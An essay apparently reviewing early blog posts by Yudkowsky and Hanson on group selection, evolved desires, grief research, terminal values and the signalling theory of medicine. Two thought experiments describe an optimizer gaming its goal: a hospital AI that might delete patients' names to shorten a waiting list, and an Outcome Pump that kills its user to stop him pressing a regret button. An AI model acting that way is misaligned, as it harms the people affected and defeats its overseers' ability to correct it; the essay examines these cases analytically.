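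Several readers objected that many animals do limit their breeding. Elephants have few young at a time, and rabbits under stress can reabsorb their fetuses. One commenter argued that a fox with food for two cubs does better to bear two than six, and called this group selection. Others replied that ordinary selection on individuals explains the smaller litter, because it is better for that fox's own descendants. Yudkowsky added a note to the post making the same distinction, using the example of a bird that lays four large eggs because more of them survive than if it laid eight small ones. Individual selection does not produce an animal that raises fewer surviving young than it could so that unrelated animals can eat. One reader fairly objected to the post's original wording, in which Yudkowsky wrote that individual selection would obviously not produce restraint in breeding.

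### What Wade's beetles did

Yudkowsky wrote that, about a decade after the controversy, Michael Wade artificially created the conditions for group selection in a laboratory by repeatedly selecting insect populations for low numbers of adults. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than limit their own breeding.

Wade described the experiment in a 1976 paper, "Group selections among laboratory populations of *Tribolium*", the only work of his that the book version cites. He kept many separate populations of a flour beetle and counted the adults in each every 37 days. In one treatment he used the largest populations to found the next set, and in another the smallest. In the controls he did not choose between populations, so only selection among individual beetles could change them.

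Over nine of these intervals the controls shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50. Selection among individuals was evidently favouring traits that kept numbers down. The populations that Wade selected for size responded within three or four generations, and at times differed from the controls by more than 200 per cent. He showed that selection between groups could change a species quickly, even against strong selection within groups.

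Wade then measured nine traits to find out how the populations had changed. On average, adults in the low-selected populations ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than adults in the controls did. But the low-selected populations differed greatly from one another, varying significantly in five of the nine traits. Some had more cannibalism than the controls, others took longer to develop, and others laid fewer eggs. Wade's explanation was that a population can stay small in many ways.

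The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later looked for Yudkowsky's result in the paper and could not find it, and a commenter under the original post called his account "not completely accurate". They were right about the result as Yudkowsky stated it. The paper does support a weaker claim, that selection for small populations led to more cannibalism in some of them, but it does not support the detail about female larvae. Yudkowsky also said the insects had not restrained their breeding, although some populations laid fewer eggs, which is close to restraint. Wade's measurements do not show whether those beetles laid fewer eggs to anyone's benefit or were simply less healthy.

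The experiment was also not quite a test of Wynne-Edwards's theory, because he expected groups to succeed by avoiding famine and outlasting their rivals, whereas Wade selected for small populations regardless of how they became small. One reader, in the comment *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, argued that the experiment vindicated group selection, since the populations had become small and it did not matter how. The reader was right that group selection can work, but the argument does not settle whether it would produce the particular behaviour that Wynne-Edwards predicted, which Yudkowsky was disputing.

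### The defence of selection between groups

A month after the post, David Sloan Wilson and the biologist E. O. Wilson published "Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology" (2007), the best-known modern defence of group selection. They agreed that biologists in the 1960s had been right to stop explaining any trait as good for the group, but thought the field had then gone too far by concluding that selection between groups hardly ever matters. Selfish individuals beat altruists within a group, but groups of altruists beat selfish groups, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Biologists call this view multilevel selection. The Wilsons thought selection between groups had sometimes been so much the stronger effect that the group became an organism, as when single cells evolved into many-celled animals.

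Yudkowsky had already granted part of this in the post, where he wrote that group selection had revived in a "drastically different form" and that anyone who ignored the way a population divides into neighbourhoods would get the mathematics wrong. When the economist Barkley Rosser told him that mathematical geneticists defended selection at several levels, he asked how they could do otherwise, since anyone can create group selection in a laboratory. But he doubted that it could build complicated traits requiring large sacrifices over millions of years, unless something such as punishment or a cell wall kept selfish individuals in check. The two were closer than the tone of their exchange suggests, since Rosser agreed that George Williams had correctly refuted Wynne-Edwards in 1966.

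Mice may provide a natural example of selection between groups. Males with one copy of a gene called the *t*-allele pass it on in 85 to 95 per cent of their sperm, and males with two copies are sterile. Sinervo reports that the geneticist Richard Lewontin expected the gene to reach a frequency of 0.70, but its observed frequency was 0.36. Mice live in small groups with about two males each, so sometimes both males are sterile and the group dies out, which removes its copies of the gene from the population. Commenters under Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether this explanation was necessary. If the explanation is right, selection between groups roughly halves the frequency of a harmful gene without any mouse making a sacrifice for its group.

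Farm hens are a clearer case, because breeders controlled the selection. From the 1990s, William Muir bred from the most productive cages of hens instead of the most productive individual birds. According to Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026), deaths from pecking fell from 68 per cent to under 9 per cent by the sixth generation, and egg production more than doubled. Selecting whole cages made the hens gentler because a cage full of bullies lays badly, even though an individual hen can lay well by bullying its cagemates. This was roughly the kind of result the early group selectionists had hoped for.

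Marín, Clark and colleagues, including Wade, (2026) counted 280 studies that supported multilevel selection, 180 in laboratories and 100 in the field, in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*. The total is limited as evidence because they counted a study as support if it explicitly measured selection at more than one level, whether or not the group level was stronger. They left out studies that offered group selection only as a possible explanation, and they acknowledge that journals prefer positive results. In 25 studies that allowed a direct comparison, selection was about as strong between groups as between individuals. The review is good evidence that selection between groups is real and measurable, but it does not establish how often selection between groups overrides selection within groups.

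Many biologists are still not convinced that group selection is a useful idea. Scientific American's *What's Good for the Group* (January 2009) joked that mentioning it was a way to start a brawl at an evolution conference. Pinker (2012) argued in *The False Allure of Group Selection* that it makes less sense the more carefully one thinks about it. In 2010, E. O. Wilson and two colleagues published a paper attacking the usual explanation of altruism through kinship, which drew a reply with more than 130 authors. Why Evolution Is True's *The kin selection argument continues with those denying its importance holding firm* (2015) describes Wilson's side as largely alone among specialists in social behaviour. Part of the disagreement is about how to count, since many theorists regard kin selection and multilevel selection as two ways of adding up the same births and deaths.

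Nobody in this dispute is trying to revive the theory that Yudkowsky attacked. Even Turchin, who defends multilevel selection, calls Wynne-Edwards's version naive. So the post's verdict on animals that sacrifice their own breeding for the good of the species still stands. Its readers sometimes drew a broader conclusion. The LessWrong wiki entry *Group Selection* warned that merely proposing the idea would make professional biologists sigh, though Phil Goetz, a contributor, added a dissent underneath. A commenter on *Group selection update*, a 2010 LessWrong post, was more accurate, writing that experiments had demonstrated group selection but that its importance in nature was still disputed.

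### The lesson Yudkowsky drew

Yudkowsky thought the biologists had started from a picture they found beautiful and then looked for a mechanism to produce it, a mistake he had already warned readers about. Group selection gave them the answer they wanted, so they stopped looking and never asked what else it might produce.

Three days later, in *Fake Optimization Criteria* (2007), he extended the point to any rule for choosing between options. Someone who believes everyone should have a laptop could spend a million dollars on one jewelled laptop for himself or on 5,000 cheap ones for other people. The cheap laptops clearly serve the principle better, but people are good at arguing that almost any goal requires what they already wanted to do. This is usually hard to prove, because human motives are mixed and nobody can calculate exactly what a moral principle implies. Yudkowsky thought natural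 selection was a clearer test because it has a single known criterion, unaffected by human motives, so people can compare the results they expected with the actual ones.

In "Anthropomorphic Optimism" (August 2008) he explained why people don't think of the unpleasant options. A tribe facing a food shortage might agree that each couple will have only one child. Nobody would propose that everyone have as many children as possible and then eat one another's. That plan doesn't occur to people because their brains search for solutions they will like and skip most of the others to save time. But whether an option is good or bad depends on what is doing the choosing, and a process with other criteria may first reach an option that no human would have thought of.

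People can easily make the same mistake about an AI. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to make the waiting list for surgery as short as possible, and a manager tries to guess what it will do. He thinks of longer operating hours and better scheduling, and concludes that the AI will choose them because both would shorten the list. But he has considered only the options that occurred to him, and they occurred to him because he wants patients to get well, which is not part of the instruction. Deleting names would also shorten the list, as would a referral form that few doctors can complete. If only the length of the list counts, deleting every name is the best option, because it empties the list immediately.

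The manager would next have to ask what else the AI cares about and what it can do. If it has somehow acquired a concern for patients, his first guess may be right. But he needs evidence of that concern, and his own view that longer hours are sensible is not evidence. Yudkowsky's lesson gives the manager a reason to search more widely, but not a reason to assume that the AI will choose the worst thing he finds.

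On the day of the post, one reader asked whether Yudkowsky had now prepared his audience enough to start talking about AI. Yudkowsky did not answer directly. But when Rosser objected that nobody had died of group selectionism and that "tragedy" was an absurd word for it, Yudkowsky replied that he had a "unique professional perspective" on how tragic this kind of thinking was likely to be.

### Whether one episode is enough

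The laptop example is enough to show part of the lesson without the biologists. A criterion ranks options by whatever it measures, so an option can rank high without anyone liking it. The further claim, that people routinely overlook options they would dislike, is about human psychology, and a single case can show that this happens but not that it is routine.

Even in that case, Yudkowsky inferred the biologists' motives without quoting anything they wrote about their motives. Evidence, rather than beauty, may have misled them. One commenter thought the post too harsh on them for this reason, because elephants and lions visibly breed slowly and a biologist could reasonably have asked what was restraining them. Yudkowsky also called the cannibalism "massively obvious in retrospect", but how obvious a result seems afterward is a weak test of whether a careful person would have predicted it.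 A better test would collect many predictions about selection, hopeful and otherwise, and count how often each kind came true.

Another commenter pointed out that mathematicians often feel sure of a result before they look for a proof, usually without harm. A reply answered that a valid proof stays valid whatever else turns out to be true, whereas an argument about the world can look convincing because its author has left out the evidence against it. Starting from a preferred conclusion is therefore most dangerous where nobody can check the result, and predictions about machines that do not yet exist are hard to check.

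The hens and the beetles together suggest a more modest lesson than Yudkowsky's, that people can know exactly what is being selected for and still be unable to predict how a particular population will respond. Selecting whole cages did make hens kinder, as someone might have hoped. Wade applied the same criterion to all the low-selected beetle populations, but they did not all turn to cannibalism. Some ate more of their young, while others grew slowly or laid fewer eggs.

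## Why humans do not pursue what evolution selected for

Selection favours whatever spreads genes, yet hardly anyone wants to spread theirs. People use contraception, adopt strangers' children and eat sweets that harm them. Yudkowsky explained why in four posts between 11 and 13 November 2007, starting four days after his post on the biologists who expected animals to limit their breeding. His later claim that no short formula could capture what people value relied on this explanation.

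### What a sweet tooth measures

The first post, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), takes its thesis from the 1992 chapter by Tooby and Cosmides. A fitness-maximizer would work out which action would spread its genes most and take it. An adaptation-executer follows its evolved reflexes, tastes and feelings. Tooby and Cosmides thought organisms were much more like the second. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* includes a longer quotation that gives their reason, which is that natural selection cannot tailor one animal's behaviour to the situation it is in. It can only change which genes are common, after some animals have left more young than others.

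Yudkowsky's main example was the taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago, calories were scarce and sweetness was a good sign of them. People who liked sweet food ate more ripe fruit, were more likely to survive a lean season, and left more children, who inherited the taste. Their descendants have a sensor on the tongue that responds to sugar and acts on the brain to make them want more of such food. The sensor cannot detect whether eating the sugar will lead to more children.

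Yudkowsky described how, in a rich country where sugar is cheap, the same taste can now lead someone to eat more chocolate, gain weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children. According to the wiki entry, if taste buds tracked reproductive fitness, someone with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start finding lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Diet drinks are an even clearer example than chocolate, since people pay for sweetness that supplies almost no calories.

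Selection could eventually correct the taste, but very slowly. Suppose one person in a hundred has a gene that dulls the liking for sugar, and that carriers leave 3 per cent more children than others. If sugar has been cheap for seven generations, carriers have gone from 1 per cent of people to about 1.2 per cent. They would need around 155 generations, or nearly 4,000 years, to become half the population. The real change would probably be even slower, because much of the harm from overeating comes after people have had their children.

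### Causes in ancestors and causes in the brain

Later the same day, in "Evolutionary Psychology", Yudkowsky warned against reading such explanations as claims about what people want. Even if anger exists because angry ancestors had more children, he argued, a man who gets angry when someone punches him has no conscious or subconscious wish to have children. Activity in his brain causes his anger. His ancestors' reproductive history explains why he has a brain that can become angry, but that history is not a thought in his head, just as a designer's plan to make toast is not inside the toaster.

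He illustrated this with a couple who meet in a bar. The man likes the woman's clear skin, which was a sign of fertility in the ancestral environment but here comes from make-up. She likes his confident manner, which was once a sign that a man could provide for children. They use a condom, enjoy themselves and go their separate ways. Neither wants children, but both act on desires that exist because they used to produce offspring.

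The philosopher David Buller accused evolutionary psychologists of ignoring this distinction and reading hidden motives into people, much as Freud had. *Response to Buller* concedes that such inferences are wrong and that some prominent evolutionists, apparently including Hamilton, had made them, but denies that most evolutionary psychologists do. Yudkowsky was therefore following the field's more careful practice, though Hanson was much more willing to talk about hidden motives.

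### Why selection built many rewards

A squirrel has to know where the nut trees are, but no nut tree lives for the thousands of years that selection would need to build its location into squirrel genes. An animal needs a brain to learn such things, Yudkowsky wrote in *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (2007). But most brains can follow only short chains of cause and effect. A male squirrel cannot work out that the nut he eats today will turn into fat, which may keep him alive through the winter to find a mate and father young next year.

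Yudkowsky cited a 1970 experiment with chimpanzees to show how rare it is for animals to reason backwards from a goal. The experimenter locked food in a transparent box, put its key in a second locked box, and so on through five boxes. A second series of five boxes did not lead to food. Chimpanzees offered the first key to each series could learn to choose the right one by working backwards from the food. Yudkowsky knew of no animal other than primates that could do this, though a commenter suggested crows, dolphins and octopuses. Working out how food leads to offspring is far harder than choosing the right key.

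Selection produced brains that learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever behaviour a reward has followed. The reward has to come soon after the behaviour, or the animal cannot learn from it in time. The body can detect calories within hours of a meal, but grandchildren take years to arrive. So animals find calories rewarding and learn for themselves which foods supply them. Calories are rewarding because they helped the animal's ancestors reproduce, but the animal never has to think about that connection.

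*Thou Art Godshatter* asked why humans, who can reason about distant consequences, did not evolve a simple wish for fitness instead of all these rewards. Yudkowsky thought a creature with only that wish was possible in principle. It would not need hunger, because it would know that starving would prevent it from reproducing. It would not need curiosity either, if it knew that exploring had helped its ancestors. It would give up sweets as soon as they did more harm than good.

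Yudkowsky's explanation for why people do not pursue genetic fitness is historical. Brains had relied on rewards for millions of years before they could plan far ahead. When planning evolved, a fairly small change was enough for people to start planning how to get the rewards they already wanted. Selection could not replace those rewards with a single goal, just as it could not turn around the backward-facing retina. The change would also have required the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which no human had before the twentieth century.

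People therefore ended up wanting food, sex, status, allies, knowledge and many other things, each for its own sake. The term "godshatter" comes from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a superintelligence forces its data and patterns of thought into a human brain.

Many people want children, and one commenter cited sperm banks as proof. But wanting to raise a child is another of these separate desires, and adoptive parents can satisfy it without passing on any genes. Other commenters doubted that people would stay this way. James Miller asked whether descendants who wanted to maximize their fitness would come to dominate the galaxy, and another reader mentioned the Laestadians, a religious movement in which families of ten children are common. These commenters may be right about the distant future. Yudkowsky's claim was about people as they are now, and he allowed that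 another billion years of selection might produce true fitness-maximizers.

### Products that exploit the rewards

A company that knows what triggers a reward can sell the trigger. Yudkowsky had written about this in March 2007, in "Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization". A superstimulus triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything in the ancestral environment did. Biologists had already found that some birds try to sit on an artificial egg much larger than their own. Yudkowsky's examples were chocolate bars, retouched photographs of models and video games. He wrote that at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest.

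He also argued that competition was likely to make the problem worse. A company that makes its game 5 per cent more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers, so each company has a reason to make its game slightly more addictive than the others. Food sellers have a stronger incentive to add sugar than to make food healthy, because buyers can taste only the sugar.

Three deaths among many millions of players are weak evidence that civilization is collapsing, and he acknowledged that they were exceptional. Competition can also make products less harmful, as when companies began selling sugar-free sweet drinks. But the post shows why the gap between a reward and what it used to indicate can widen much faster than genes change.

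### Grief for imagined children

*An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, the book version on Read the Sequences of a February 2009 post, opens with journalist Robert Wright's summary of a 1989 study by Crawford, Salter and Jang. The researchers asked Canadian adults to imagine that two sons, or two daughters, of different ages between one day and 50 years had died in a car accident, and to judge which death would cause a parent more grief. They used a standard method to turn these choices into a scale, on which two ages are further apart the more consistently people chose one over the other. Expected grief rose with the child's age until just before adolescence and then fell.

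They compared this curve with reproductive value, which is roughly the number of children a person of a given age can still expect to have. Suppose half of all girls die before 15, and those who reach 15 have four children on average. Ignoring population growth, a 15-year-old's reproductive value is then four and a newborn's is two. If only one girl in a hundred died before 15, the newborn's value would be 3.96, almost the same as the teenager's. A high death rate among children therefore makes reproductive value rise steeply from birth.

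The grief curve correlated fairly strongly with reproductive value in modern Canada and more strongly, at 0.92, with reproductive value among the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa. Yudkowsky concluded that parents do not track reproductive value even subconsciously, because if they did, Canadians would use the Canadian figures. Parents love their children for their own sake, and the pattern of ancestral reproduction explains why. The subjects had only imagined the deaths, but this did not trouble him, because the fear of losing a child leads parents to protect it, whereas grief comes too late to save it.

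The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky gave the sample as 221 people, and a reader who went through the paper's method gave it as 436, but the researchers compared only ten ages. The ten observations are not independent, because both curves are smooth. Even if they were, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.92 would run from about 0.69 to 0.98. In 2020 another commenter pointed out that two smooth curves can easily correlate very highly by coincidence, and that the measure of reproductive value ignores the work of raising children.

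Something other than reproduction could also produce the curve. Suppose that a parent's attachment grows steadily from birth to full strength at 13, and that grief equals attachment multiplied by the years of life the child has lost, assuming a lifespan of 75. Grief would then be 32 if the child died at age 6, 62 at 13 and 45 at 30. This curve starts low, rises through childhood and then falls, so it too might match the !Kung figures better than the Canadian ones.

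Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's conclusion. He wrote that the study might show that grief has not adjusted to modern birth rates, but it did not follow that parents care about a child only for the child's own sake, because their feelings might still respond to some signs of reproductive value. Yudkowsky replied with a more modest claim than the one in his post. He said he was ruling out only an explicit motive in the brain, and agreed that parents might grieve less for a child who was already sick.

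Researchers have also studied people who had actually been bereaved. Littlefield and Rushton (1986), in *When a child dies*, used ratings from 263 parents who had lost a child. White and Fessler (2013), in *Evolutionizing Grief*, cite later research in which the death of a child of high reproductive value, such as an adolescent, was among the most painful losses. *Grief and burial in the American southwest* finds a related pattern in grave goods at an ancient Hohokam site, although the value of the dead person's labour also seems to have mattered. These results fit the general shape of the curve, but they do not repeat the comparison between Canadians and the !Kung on which Yudkowsky's argument depended.

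Biologists also disagree about whether grief is an adaptation. Nesse (2005), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding Grief*, says it is unknown whether selection shaped grief directly. *Grief Functions as an Honest Indicator of Commitment* proposes that grief shows other people how loyal the mourner is, because it burdens the mourner and is hard to fake. May (2026), in *Why Do We Grieve?*, suggests that adult grief may be an unavoidable consequence of emotions that are useful in childhood. If May is right, selection need not have tuned grief to reproductive value.

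### Tim Tyler's objection

The longest argument under the post on adaptation-executers was about whether organisms could be both adaptation-executers and fitness-maximizers. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, thought they were both. He wrote that organisms behave as they do in order to maximize fitness, and that they do this by executing adaptations. He compared them to the chess computer Deep Blue, which only executes instructions but does so to get the best position it can. He argued that organisms maximize the fitness they "expect", in the loose sense in which a machine can have expectations, and do badly when those expectations are out of date. On this view, a person who eats too much chocolate is acting on an old expectation that sugar leads to offspring.

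Another commenter replied that Deep Blue does evaluate how well it is doing at chess, whereas animals think about food, safety and mates. Z. M. Davis objected that Tyler's theory could accommodate anything, since even someone who killed herself before having children could count as maximizing her expected fitness if her expectations were mistaken enough. A theory of what people actually want rules out much more. Davis argued that once an observer knows that a kick hurts, knowing the evolutionary origin of pain does not help predict how the victim will react.

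Tyler answered that adaptive explanations were never meant to cover every case, since brains can be damaged or diseased. He was right that the two kinds of explanation are compatible. Nesse explains that biologists ask separately how a trait works, how it develops in the individual, why selection favoured it and what its earlier history was, and that a full account needs all four answers.

But Davis had the better argument about prediction. To predict who will buy a diet drink, Tyler would have to say what the buyer's body "expects" from sweetness, which he could learn only by studying what people find rewarding. Tyler's theory would then make the same predictions as Davis's, with an extra step. The comparison with Deep Blue also fails in an important way, because no part of the human brain recognizes fitness as Deep Blue recognized checkmate. Deep Blue ranked most positions by rough signs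 of strength, much as people rely on sweetness, but it would sacrifice any number of pieces to achieve checkmate.

Tyler also called the fitness-maximizer a straw man, saying nobody had ever thought that organisms maximize their actual fitness. Some anthropologists came close in the 1980s. Paul Turke and others tested whether a behaviour was adaptive partly by counting people's children. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objected that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its design and the advantage that design gave in the past. Counting children today does not test that claim, since the trait may no longer have the effect that made it common.

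### How much depends on evolutionary psychology

Some of Yudkowsky's evolutionary stories deserve the common complaint that such stories are easy to invent. In another early post, summarized in *Less Wrong 2007 articles summaries*, he attributed people's bad reasoning about politics to the ancestral environment, where being on the wrong side could get a person killed and being on the right side might bring food, sex or the death of a rival. This explanation is plausible, but he did not test it. One reader of the post on grief suggested that researchers be required to publish their predictions before collecting any data.

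Some evolutionary psychologists make predictions that could turn out false. White and Fessler reasoned that because the ancestral environment had no photographs, the mind might treat a realistic one as a sign that its subject is nearby. They therefore expected mourners who often looked at photographs to mistake more sights and sounds for the dead. In a survey of 164 recently bereaved pet owners, how often people looked at photographs was the strongest predictor of such mistakes. The survey cannot show that the photographs caused the mistakes, because people who constantly think about a dead pet may both look at its picture more and mistake more noises for it.

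Another dispute is about whether the mind consists of many specialized parts, or modules, each with its own evolved task. The biologist PZ Myers objected that the brain has no module for liking broccoli. The evolutionary psychologist Robert Kurzban answered in *What Does PZ Myers Despise?* that nobody had claimed it did. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that people end up wanting many different things, whether or not the mind has such modules. If most adult desires come from a few inborn rewards and a lot of learning, selection explains less about which things people want, but they may want just as many. Yudkowsky's own examples of things people want include the music of Bach, which did not exist in the ancestral environment.

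Critics also doubt that people everywhere share the same Stone Age mind. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) found in *The weirdest people in the world* that psychologists often generalize about humanity from people in rich Western countries, although results vary substantially between populations. Genes have also kept changing. The ability to digest milk as an adult became common in some populations only after people began keeping animals, and geneticists argued in December 2007 that population growth had sped up human evolution. Yudkowsky's figure of fifty thousand years therefore matters less than how recently sugar became cheap.

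Evolutionary psychologists had also disputed the research on bias that gave the blog its name, arguing that people reason better than it suggested. If they were right, Yudkowsky was relying on two fields that contradicted each other. *Ending the Rationality Wars*, by a group of philosophers, argues that the disagreement was mostly rhetoric and that neither side rejected the other's central claims.

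The main conclusion of the November posts is less likely to be wrong than many of the stories told to support it, because it does not depend on an accurate picture of life fifty thousand years ago. People enjoy sex with contraception and sweetness without calories, and for nearly all of their history they had no concept of genetic fitness.

### From many desires to short instructions

In the comments on "Thou Art Godshatter", one reader complained that Yudkowsky was repeating himself about evolution and asked for his thoughts on AI. Another guessed that he was preparing to discuss it. Two days after that post, Yudkowsky published "Terminal Values and Instrumental Values", which is about how any planner chooses and uses almost no biology.

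A terminal value is something wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something wanted as a means. Yudkowsky described someone who picks up the car keys to drive to a shop for chocolate. If the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the shop's chocolate, the person no longer has that reason to pick up the keys. In decision theory, the expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over every possible outcome *o*, where P is the probability of the outcome given the action and U is how much the planner values it. If the chocolate is worth 10 and the shop has a 90 per cent chance of stocking it, the trip is worth 9. After the earthquake the trip is worth nothing, although the person likes chocolate as much as before.

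People easily lose track of this distinction when they argue about goals. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may treat less crime as the final aim, although they want it for the sake of people's lives and happiness. An opponent may also want less crime but value freedom as well. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write down all their values and how they connect, or remember how they acquired each one.

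In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", published on 24 November, he imagined a device that acts on a goal without understanding it. A man in a wheelchair sees that his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, a small time machine that keeps resetting time until it lets an outcome stand. He can set the probability of a reset for each outcome. If it resets 99 per cent of the time when a coin lands heads and 1 per cent of the time when it lands tails, a fair coin will end up tails at odds of 99 to 1. The man points the device at his mother and sets it to reset less often the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body through the air.

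The device has followed its setting exactly. If a rescue was a hundred times as likely as an explosion, but the device keeps the explosion a hundred thousand times as often because it throws her further, the explosion becomes a thousand times as likely as the rescue. The device also has a button for users who regret the result, but it avoids outcomes in which anyone presses the button, so a burning beam falls on the man before he can reach it.

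If he had specified that his mother must be alive, she might have survived with terrible burns. If he had also ruled out injuries to her, a firefighter might have died. A human rescuer wouldn't need a list of conditions, because the rescuer already cares about these things and would never think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if it includes all of human morality or whoever grants it already shares that morality.

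Only some of the premises in this argument come from biology. The claim that selection left people with many rewards, but none for fitness itself, is biological and well supported. The claim that these desires have no short description is about information. It is plausible because selection had no tendency to keep desires simple, but a long history of selection can also have a simple result, such as equal numbers of males and females. Whether people should get what they desire is a moral question.

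The explosion depends on the same premise about optimization as the hospital example, in which deleting every name was the best way to shorten the waiting list. That premise does not depend on how human desires arose. Applying the story to AI also requires the engineering premise that the builders will have to write down the machine's goal, which commenters on "Fake Utility Functions" would soon question. In a note added many years later, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not been arguing that an advanced AI would fail to understand what people value. A machine that understood a rescue as well as a firefighter does could act safely on a short request, but only if it also cared about the people involved.

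## Hanson's posts on evolved self-deception and hidden motives

Hanson had written about the evolution of selfishness a year before Yudkowsky began his series. In *Hide Sociobiology Like Sex?*, published on the blog's first day, he asked why adults prefer to teach children about altruism when self-interest explains so much of human behaviour. He was responding to an essay by the psychologist David Barash, who accepted Nietzsche's claim that society praises self-sacrifice because an unselfish "sucker" is useful to everyone else. Barash also agreed with Freud that educators send children into an aggressive world like polar explorers in summer clothes. But he wanted schools to teach sociobiology in stages suited to the pupils' age, as they do with sex.

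Barash argued that a hurried course would cover only the selfish side of evolution and leave out the altruistic side. He also thought humans might be the only animals able to refuse what their genes incline them to do. Hanson doubted this and did not see why it would be a reason to wait. He suggested that Barash was acting out of self-interest by encouraging other people to be suckers. That is a weak argument, because people can gain from giving advice and still be right. Hanson also quoted Barash's better point, about teaching only half the theory, but did not answer it. One commenter doubted that schools hide selfishness, since children read history and Shakespeare.

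Hanson ends the post by asking what people give up when they overcome bias. If some biases exist because they helped people get on with others, someone who gets rid of them may lose friends or status.

### Why a liar might do better to believe the lie

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A liar who knows the truth may hesitate, look nervous or contradict himself. Listeners who notice these signs avoid being cheated, so selection makes people better at noticing them. Someone who believes the falsehood gives no such signs. Yudkowsky's 2001 story about the would-be chief who honestly overrates himself uses the same idea.

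False beliefs also do harm, because people act on them. Suppose a hunter exaggerates his skill to get into a hunting party, and a place in it is worth ten meals to him. If others believe a knowing liar half the time and a sincere boaster 80 per cent of the time, sincerity gains him three meals on average. He benefits overall only if he loses fewer than three by attempting hunts that are too hard for him. So the theory predicts self-deception mainly where other people's opinions matter a lot and mistakes do little harm.

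Hanson combined this with signalling, behaviour whose function is to show others a hidden quality or loyalty. A signal is informative only if people who lack the quality would not find it worth sending. Suppose a friendship is worth ten meals to a loyal friend and four to someone who will soon drift away. Both would give up three meals for a gift, so a gift of that size proves nothing. Only the loyal friend would give up six, which proves his loyalty even if the gift is useless. Signalling would explain why people give such gifts, and self-deception why they sincerely believe they have another reason.

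### Medicine as a way to show that you care

Hanson applied this theory most fully to medicine. In *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002), he had already blamed evolved intuitions for errors in people's thinking about health policy. On the blog, he started with evidence that much medicine does little good.

His post *RAND Health Insurance Experiment* (2007) describes a study that ran from 1974 to 1982. Researchers randomly assigned 7,700 people in six American cities to insurance that covered either all or part of the cost of their care for three to five years. People with free care used 30 to 40 per cent more of it, but the researchers found no significant benefit on five general measures of health. On more specific measures, people with free care had slightly better eyesight, and their blood pressure was 0.8 millimetres of mercury lower.

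Hanson set the eyesight result aside because glasses are "basically physics". The blood pressure result was significant at the 3 per cent level, but he attributed it to luck because the researchers had looked at about thirty measures. If free care had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 per cent. But doctors already had drugs that lower blood pressure, so it was one of the measures most likely to improve. The researchers also calculated that free care reduced the risk of dying by 10 per cent among the quarter of participants at highest risk. Hanson discounted this figure because it came mostly from the blood pressure result and because the researchers had chosen the risk index after the experiment began.

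Hanson concluded that people who would not pay for a treatment themselves should not bother with it when someone else offers to pay. A doctor with 30 years in practice objected in the comments that even the participants who paid had good insurance, which limited their costs to $1,000 a year. He had known patients who could not afford care and died. That autumn, the economist John Nyman pointed out that 6.7 per cent of the adults who had to share costs left the experiment voluntarily, compared with 0.4 per cent of those with free care. He suspected that many left because they needed expensive hospital treatment that their old insurance would cover. If so, the people who stayed were healthier than the original group. Hanson called this a valid concern and another reason to repeat the experiment.

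In *Cut Medicine in Half* (Cato Unbound, 2007), Hanson proposed that the United States halve its medical spending. He cited studies of regional differences, including one of patients in their last six months of life, which found that an extra $1,000 of spending per patient was associated with anything from five more days of life to twenty fewer. The three health economists who replied agreed with much of his diagnosis. David Cutler, quoted by Econlib, thought 35 per cent of the nation's medical bill could be cut without loss. But he objected that halving it would take people back to something like the medicine of 1975, and that the newer treatments were worth their cost. Dana Goldman called Hanson "half right" in Cato Unbound (2007) and warned that patients often give up care they need when they have to pay more. Alan Garber similarly argued that cuts in general would remove valuable treatments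 along with poor ones.

Later experiments have given mixed results. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. After about two years, the coverage had reduced depression but not significantly improved blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. "Health Insurance and Mortality" (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2021) studied letters that the US tax authority sent to 3.9 million randomly chosen households that had paid a penalty for being uninsured. The letters led more people to get insurance and reduced deaths among the middle-aged. Hanson had acknowledged that the RAND experiment was too small to detect effects on deaths directly. The larger study is therefore good evidence against his advice to skip care that others pay for, though it does not show that the most expensive treatments are worth their price.

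In *Showing that you care* (*Medical Hypotheses*, 2007), Hanson tried to explain why people buy so much medicine. He assumed that human ancestors with more allies had higher status, but that nobody could be sure which allies would stay loyal. In his account, people judged loyalty partly by who helped whom in a health crisis, so those who nursed a sick ally and let others see it looked more reliable. People today would have inherited this habit, and would spend enough on a sick relative to distinguish themselves from anyone who cared less.

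The theory would explain why families, firms and nations provide medical care more readily than other kinds of help. It would also explain why patients pay more attention to a hospital's reputation than to private information about how well its treatments work. If the purpose of care is to show concern, a treatment has to look good to other people, whether or not it helps the patient.

Hanson had written the paper ten years earlier, and reviewers had kept rejecting it. When he announced its publication in a March 2008 post, also called *Showing That You Care*, he included some of their comments. One reviewer doubted that taxpayers care much about paying for an anonymous stranger's treatment, and another pointed out that national insurance mostly covers people who are nobody's allies. A third suggested instead that people who pay for others' health care may want doctors to find a cure in case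 they or their families get the same disease.

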